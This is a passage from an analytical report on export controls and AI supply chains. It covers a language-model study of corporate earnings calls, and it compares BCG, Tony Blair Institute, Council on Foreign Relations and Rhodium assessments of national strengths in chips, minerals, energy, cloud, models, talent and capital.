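Studies of thousands of companies can show how often customers look for substitutes when a supplier uses its power, which single cases cannot. Other studies compare countries input by input, and their findings differ on which inputs matter most, largely because they measure different things.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies hold regular earnings calls, in which executives report results and answer questions from financial analysts. For *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton and colleagues collected transcripts of these calls from 2008 onwards, along with analysts' reports on companies and industries. The March 2026 version draws on about 1.2 million documents, including call transcripts from companies listed in mainland China.

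Open-weight language models first picked out the documents that discussed tariffs, sanctions or export controls. They then answered about 55 questions on each, such as which government had acted, which products it had targeted and whether the company had changed its prices, suppliers or research. A change counted only if the company itself attributed it to the policy. For example, a factory expansion would count if the company said it was expanding because of tariffs, but not if it complained about tariffs and announced the expansion separately.

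Clayton and colleagues report that companies hit by tariffs mostly change their prices, while companies hit by export controls are disproportionately likely to invest in research and development. A likely reason is that a tariff only makes an input more expensive, so a company can pay it and pass on the cost. An export control can make the input unavailable at any price, so the company has to find or invent a substitute.

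The estimated size of the effect has changed as the data have grown. The newest estimates come from *Discussion* (Pflueger 2026), a commentary for a central bankers' conference. The table shows how much more likely firms targeted by export controls were to report increasing their research than other firms in the comparison.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1,937 | 4,573 |
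| All receiving firms, simple comparison | 24 percentage points | 35 points |
| Receiving firms outside China, allowing for industry and period | 3 points (could be zero) | 18 points |
| Chinese receiving firms, allowing for industry and period | 33 points | 37 points |

More than doubling the sample hardly changed the Chinese figure but moved the figure for other countries from almost nothing to 18 points. The evidence is therefore much firmer for Chinese companies than for export controls in general.

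In May 2026 slides, Clayton and colleagues sort the Chinese companies' motives into three groups. Some companies want to build the blocked technology themselves, others want to redesign their products to avoid it, and others want to sell to customers who now need a local supplier. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, on the US Entity List since 2019, told investors that it was working with Huawei to build AI models on Chinese hardware and software.

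More research does not guarantee a working substitute or a healthy company. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that there is little evidence on how the controls affect the finances of the firms they target. *Hierarchies of Adaptation* (Schmitz, 2025), which used language models to classify 20,013 earnings calls, argues that some firms can profit from such restrictions or reorganise around them, while others cannot.

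### What executives leave out

Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that executives may not speak candidly about pressure from their own government. Executives may also keep quiet about foreign pressure. Of 100 Chinese companies on American export-control lists, the models found only 25 that had ever said on a call that export controls affected them. That is still nearly four times the rate among other Chinese companies, so the method does detect something real.

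Analysts have less reason to be tactful than executives, and their reports show broadly the same patterns as the calls. But this check is weakest for China, where the main finding is strongest. In the June 2025 version, the reports on single companies covered only 28 Chinese firms in 2024, while the transcripts from mainland China covered 4,871. Chinese executives may also want to advertise new research, because Beijing rewards self-reliance. The calls could therefore understate the harm from export controls and overstate the research that follows.

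In a November 2025 discussion of the study by Clayton and colleagues, Asaf Manela of Washington University in St. Louis warned that a language model trained on recent text may interpret a 2010 earnings call in light of the later use of rare earths as a weapon. He asked whether this explains why Brexit, which threatened new tariffs between Britain and the EU, does not show up in the graphs. He also questioned the finding that most pressure passes between the United States and China. Researchers who compiled sanctions by hand found that European countries used them most and African countries were the most frequent targets. African companies hold few earnings calls, so a study based on calls would miss much of the pressure on African countries.

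In *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*, Iacoviello (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, objects to the yes-or-no answers because a company that adds two researchers and one that builds a laboratory both count as raising research. He also found that one of the models, Llama, seemed to miss cuts in investment. But in his own work on tariffs, what companies said matched changes in their actual investment fairly well.

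Clayton and colleagues asked research assistants to check about 500 documents from 2025 for any effect of tariffs. The assistants reached the same answer as the models in 441 of the 469 cases where all three models agreed. Most of the errors were effects the models had missed, and correcting for them raised the estimated share of affected firms from 37 to 44 per cent. Manela replies that human readers have the same hindsight as the models. A test on tariffs also does not establish how well the models identify research spending.

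### Which goods governments withhold

The same documents give a rough ranking of inputs by how often governments use them. In the March 2026 version, semiconductors and their supply chain account for 45 per cent of the export-control pressure that companies report, and metals and minerals for 15 per cent. The United States imposes 63 per cent of the total, and China is the target of 64 per cent. These are shares of companies' reports, not of trade or damage, so an industry counts for more if it has many listed companies that often report such pressure.

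Clayton and colleagues also tested whether Washington picks the goods that would hurt China most. They extended the cost model described earlier by adding how much the target spends on each good:

loss ∝ share of spending × 1/(*e* − 1) × −ln(1 − share controlled)

Here *e* is again the ease of switching suppliers. An American company selling a good in the top 1 per cent by this measure was about 2.8 times as likely as one selling a typical good to report export controls or sanctions aimed at China. Washington seems to favour chokepoints, but the measure explains only a little of the variation in which companies Washington restricts. One reason is that the test counts only direct trade, so it leaves out chips that Washington can stop Taiwan from selling.

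The formula also understates the importance of inputs that countries spend little on. Suppose chips make up 2 per cent of a country's spending, *e* is 3 and one supplier controls 90 per cent. The loss is 2 per cent × 0.5 × 2.3, or about 2.3 per cent. For a metal that makes up 0.001 per cent of spending, with *e* at 1.5 and 99 per cent control, the loss is 0.001 per cent × 2 × 4.6, or about 0.009 per cent. The calculated loss is about 250 times smaller for the metal, even if a factory cannot run without it. Spending-based rankings will therefore tend to rank materials such as gallium too low.

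### How BCG scores countries

Lang and colleagues at the consultancy BCG measure what each country has. Their 2026 index uses 19 variables under six headings.

| Heading | Variables | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4 | venture funding, technology companies' research and capital spending, state and pension funds |
| Talent | 3 | leading researchers, leading institutions, AI job titles |
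| Intellectual property | 6 | influential papers, notable models, model quality, patents |
| Data | 2 | mobile-broadband subscriptions and their affordability |
| Energy | 2 | electricity price, wait for a grid connection |
| Compute | 2 | data-centre capacity, access to advanced chips |

For most variables, the country with the highest value scores 1 and the others score in proportion. BCG then averages the scores under each heading, except data, where it multiplies the two scores. It does not combine the six headings into a total.

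The compute score shows what averaging can hide. The United States had more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 31, so China scores about 0.62 on capacity. Chip access never scores below 0.5, even under the tightest restrictions. If China gets that minimum, its compute score is

(0.62 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.56

This puts China at more than half the American level. But a footnote in the same article cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much computing power suited to AI. BCG used total data-centre capacity because it could not find comparable figures on AI capacity for every country.

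BCG concludes that the United States has kept its lead through talent and capital, while China has narrowed the gap in compute and is close behind in models. China's largest technology companies spent $63 billion on capital projects in 2025, compared with more than $400 billion for the largest American ones. BCG also expects the two countries' technologies to become so incompatible that other governments and companies may soon have to choose between them. Its urgency calls for some caution, because BCG sells advice to clients facing that choice and ends the article with questions for chief executives. Start-ups can still run Chinese models on American clouds, which suggests that mixing the two remains practical. BCG's commercial interest affects the scores less, but outsiders cannot fully recalculate them because some use proprietary data.

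### Why adding up inputs can mislead

Readers of such an index may be tempted to add up the headings themselves. Consider two invented countries. Northland scores 0.9 on all six inputs but buys all its chips from one foreign supplier. Southland scores 0.6 on all six and makes its own chips. If the supplier stops selling and Northland's compute score falls to 0.1, the averages are

Northland: (5 × 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 6 = 0.77

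Southland: 0.6

Northland still looks stronger, although its researchers, money and power stations now have few chips to work with. If AI needs all six inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the limit, and Northland can do only a sixth as much as Southland. In practice, a country can make up for some missing chips with better engineering or rented compute, so Northland's real capacity lies between the two calculations. But its government knows this before any cut-off and may make concessions on other matters to keep the chips coming, so its total of 0.9 overstates its freedom of action.

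An index of this kind can also underrate a small country that others depend on. None of BCG's 19 variables covers critical minerals, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines, so a country could score close to zero on every heading and still make the one machine that everyone else needs. BCG's text describes South Korea's memory chips as a strength that the two superpowers "cannot easily route around", but they add nothing to the scores.

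### Two assessments without a total

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, designed its framework to keep such questions separate. In it, Sim and colleagues ask how exposed a country is to losing a technology, how much the loss would matter and whether the government can do anything about it. Each question has four indicators, scored from 1 to 5. Time to replace, for example, scores 1 if a country could restore the capability within weeks and 5 if that would take many years or might be impossible. They decline to rank technologies because they think numbers would make judgements about things like coercion look more precise than they are.

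Their examples still suggest a ranking of inputs. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of British cloud revenue, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider in a year. Sim and colleagues advise Britain to manage this dependence because it could not realistically build a rival. They rate Singapore's dependence on AI models as extreme in training but only moderate in use, since customers can switch models or adapt open ones. They therefore treat clouds as harder to replace than models. Larry Ellison, the chairman of the cloud company Oracle, is a major donor to the institute, so their advice on clouds needs careful examination, though the low switching rate supports it.

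One of the framework's indicators gives the lowest risk score to suppliers in closely allied countries. This now looks outdated, because two months after the framework appeared, the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers in allied countries along with everyone else.

A Council on Foreign Relations analysis uses one author's judgement, rather than scores, to separate countries that lead in developing AI from those that use it widely and those that control an input others need. The United States and China lead in development, but a Microsoft report ranked the United States twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan belong to the third group. Japan makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits, an input that is easy to overlook in broad comparisons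 of AI power. Readers cannot recalculate the result without scores, but keeping the groups separate prevents a country's strength in one from hiding its weakness in another.

### Where the studies agree

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also gives no total score. It compares China with the "G7+", a group of advanced economies, one layer at a time. The table shows its conclusions alongside those of BCG and the Council on Foreign Relations.

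| Input | Lang and colleagues | Council on Foreign Relations | Goujon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | China narrowing the gap in compute | US leads in design; Taiwan and the Netherlands hold chokepoints | G7+ dominant |
| Raw materials | not scored | China has exceptional leverage | China dominant |
| Energy | grid delays hold back the US | China ahead | China leads |
| Cloud | US dominant | US strong | G7+ dominant |
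| Models | China close behind | US leads | equal |
| Capital | US ahead | US dominant | no separate verdict |
| Talent | US ahead | US lead not assured | no separate verdict |

None of these studies ranks all the inputs by leverage, but they agree that China's main weakness is chips and America's is raw materials. These two groups of goods also dominate the export controls that companies mention in their reports. China has an advantage in energy, but it mainly helps China at home.

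The studies disagree most about talent and capital. BCG's case for American leadership rests mainly on these two inputs, but the work on coercion hardly mentions them. BCG assesses who can build and sell the most AI, and researchers and money clearly help with that. Clayton and colleagues count what governments have cut off, and a government can rarely cut a rival off from the rival's own engineers or savings. Minerals are missing from BCG's scores but rank near the top of any list based on concentration of supply, such as Akimitsu's.

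Studies reach different verdicts on models because some measure quality and others measure use. Goujon and colleagues rate American and Chinese models as equal in quality, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a RAND study in which American chatbots received 93 per cent of visits to the main American and Chinese services in August 2025. That figure leaves out downloaded models, so it understates Chinese use.

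The results also depend on whether a study groups allies together. Goujon and colleagues' conclusion about chips, like the earlier estimate of American financial power, describes American power only if allies cooperate. BCG scores countries separately, which avoids that assumption but leaves out what allies can do together.

All these rankings also describe a single point in time, and they may not last. Chinese companies report spending more on replacing the goods that Washington restricts, so the inputs ranked highest as chokepoints may lose their place sooner than those that no government has yet withheld. Of the four assessments, only the Tony Blair Institute's scores how long replacement would take, and it scores each technology separately.
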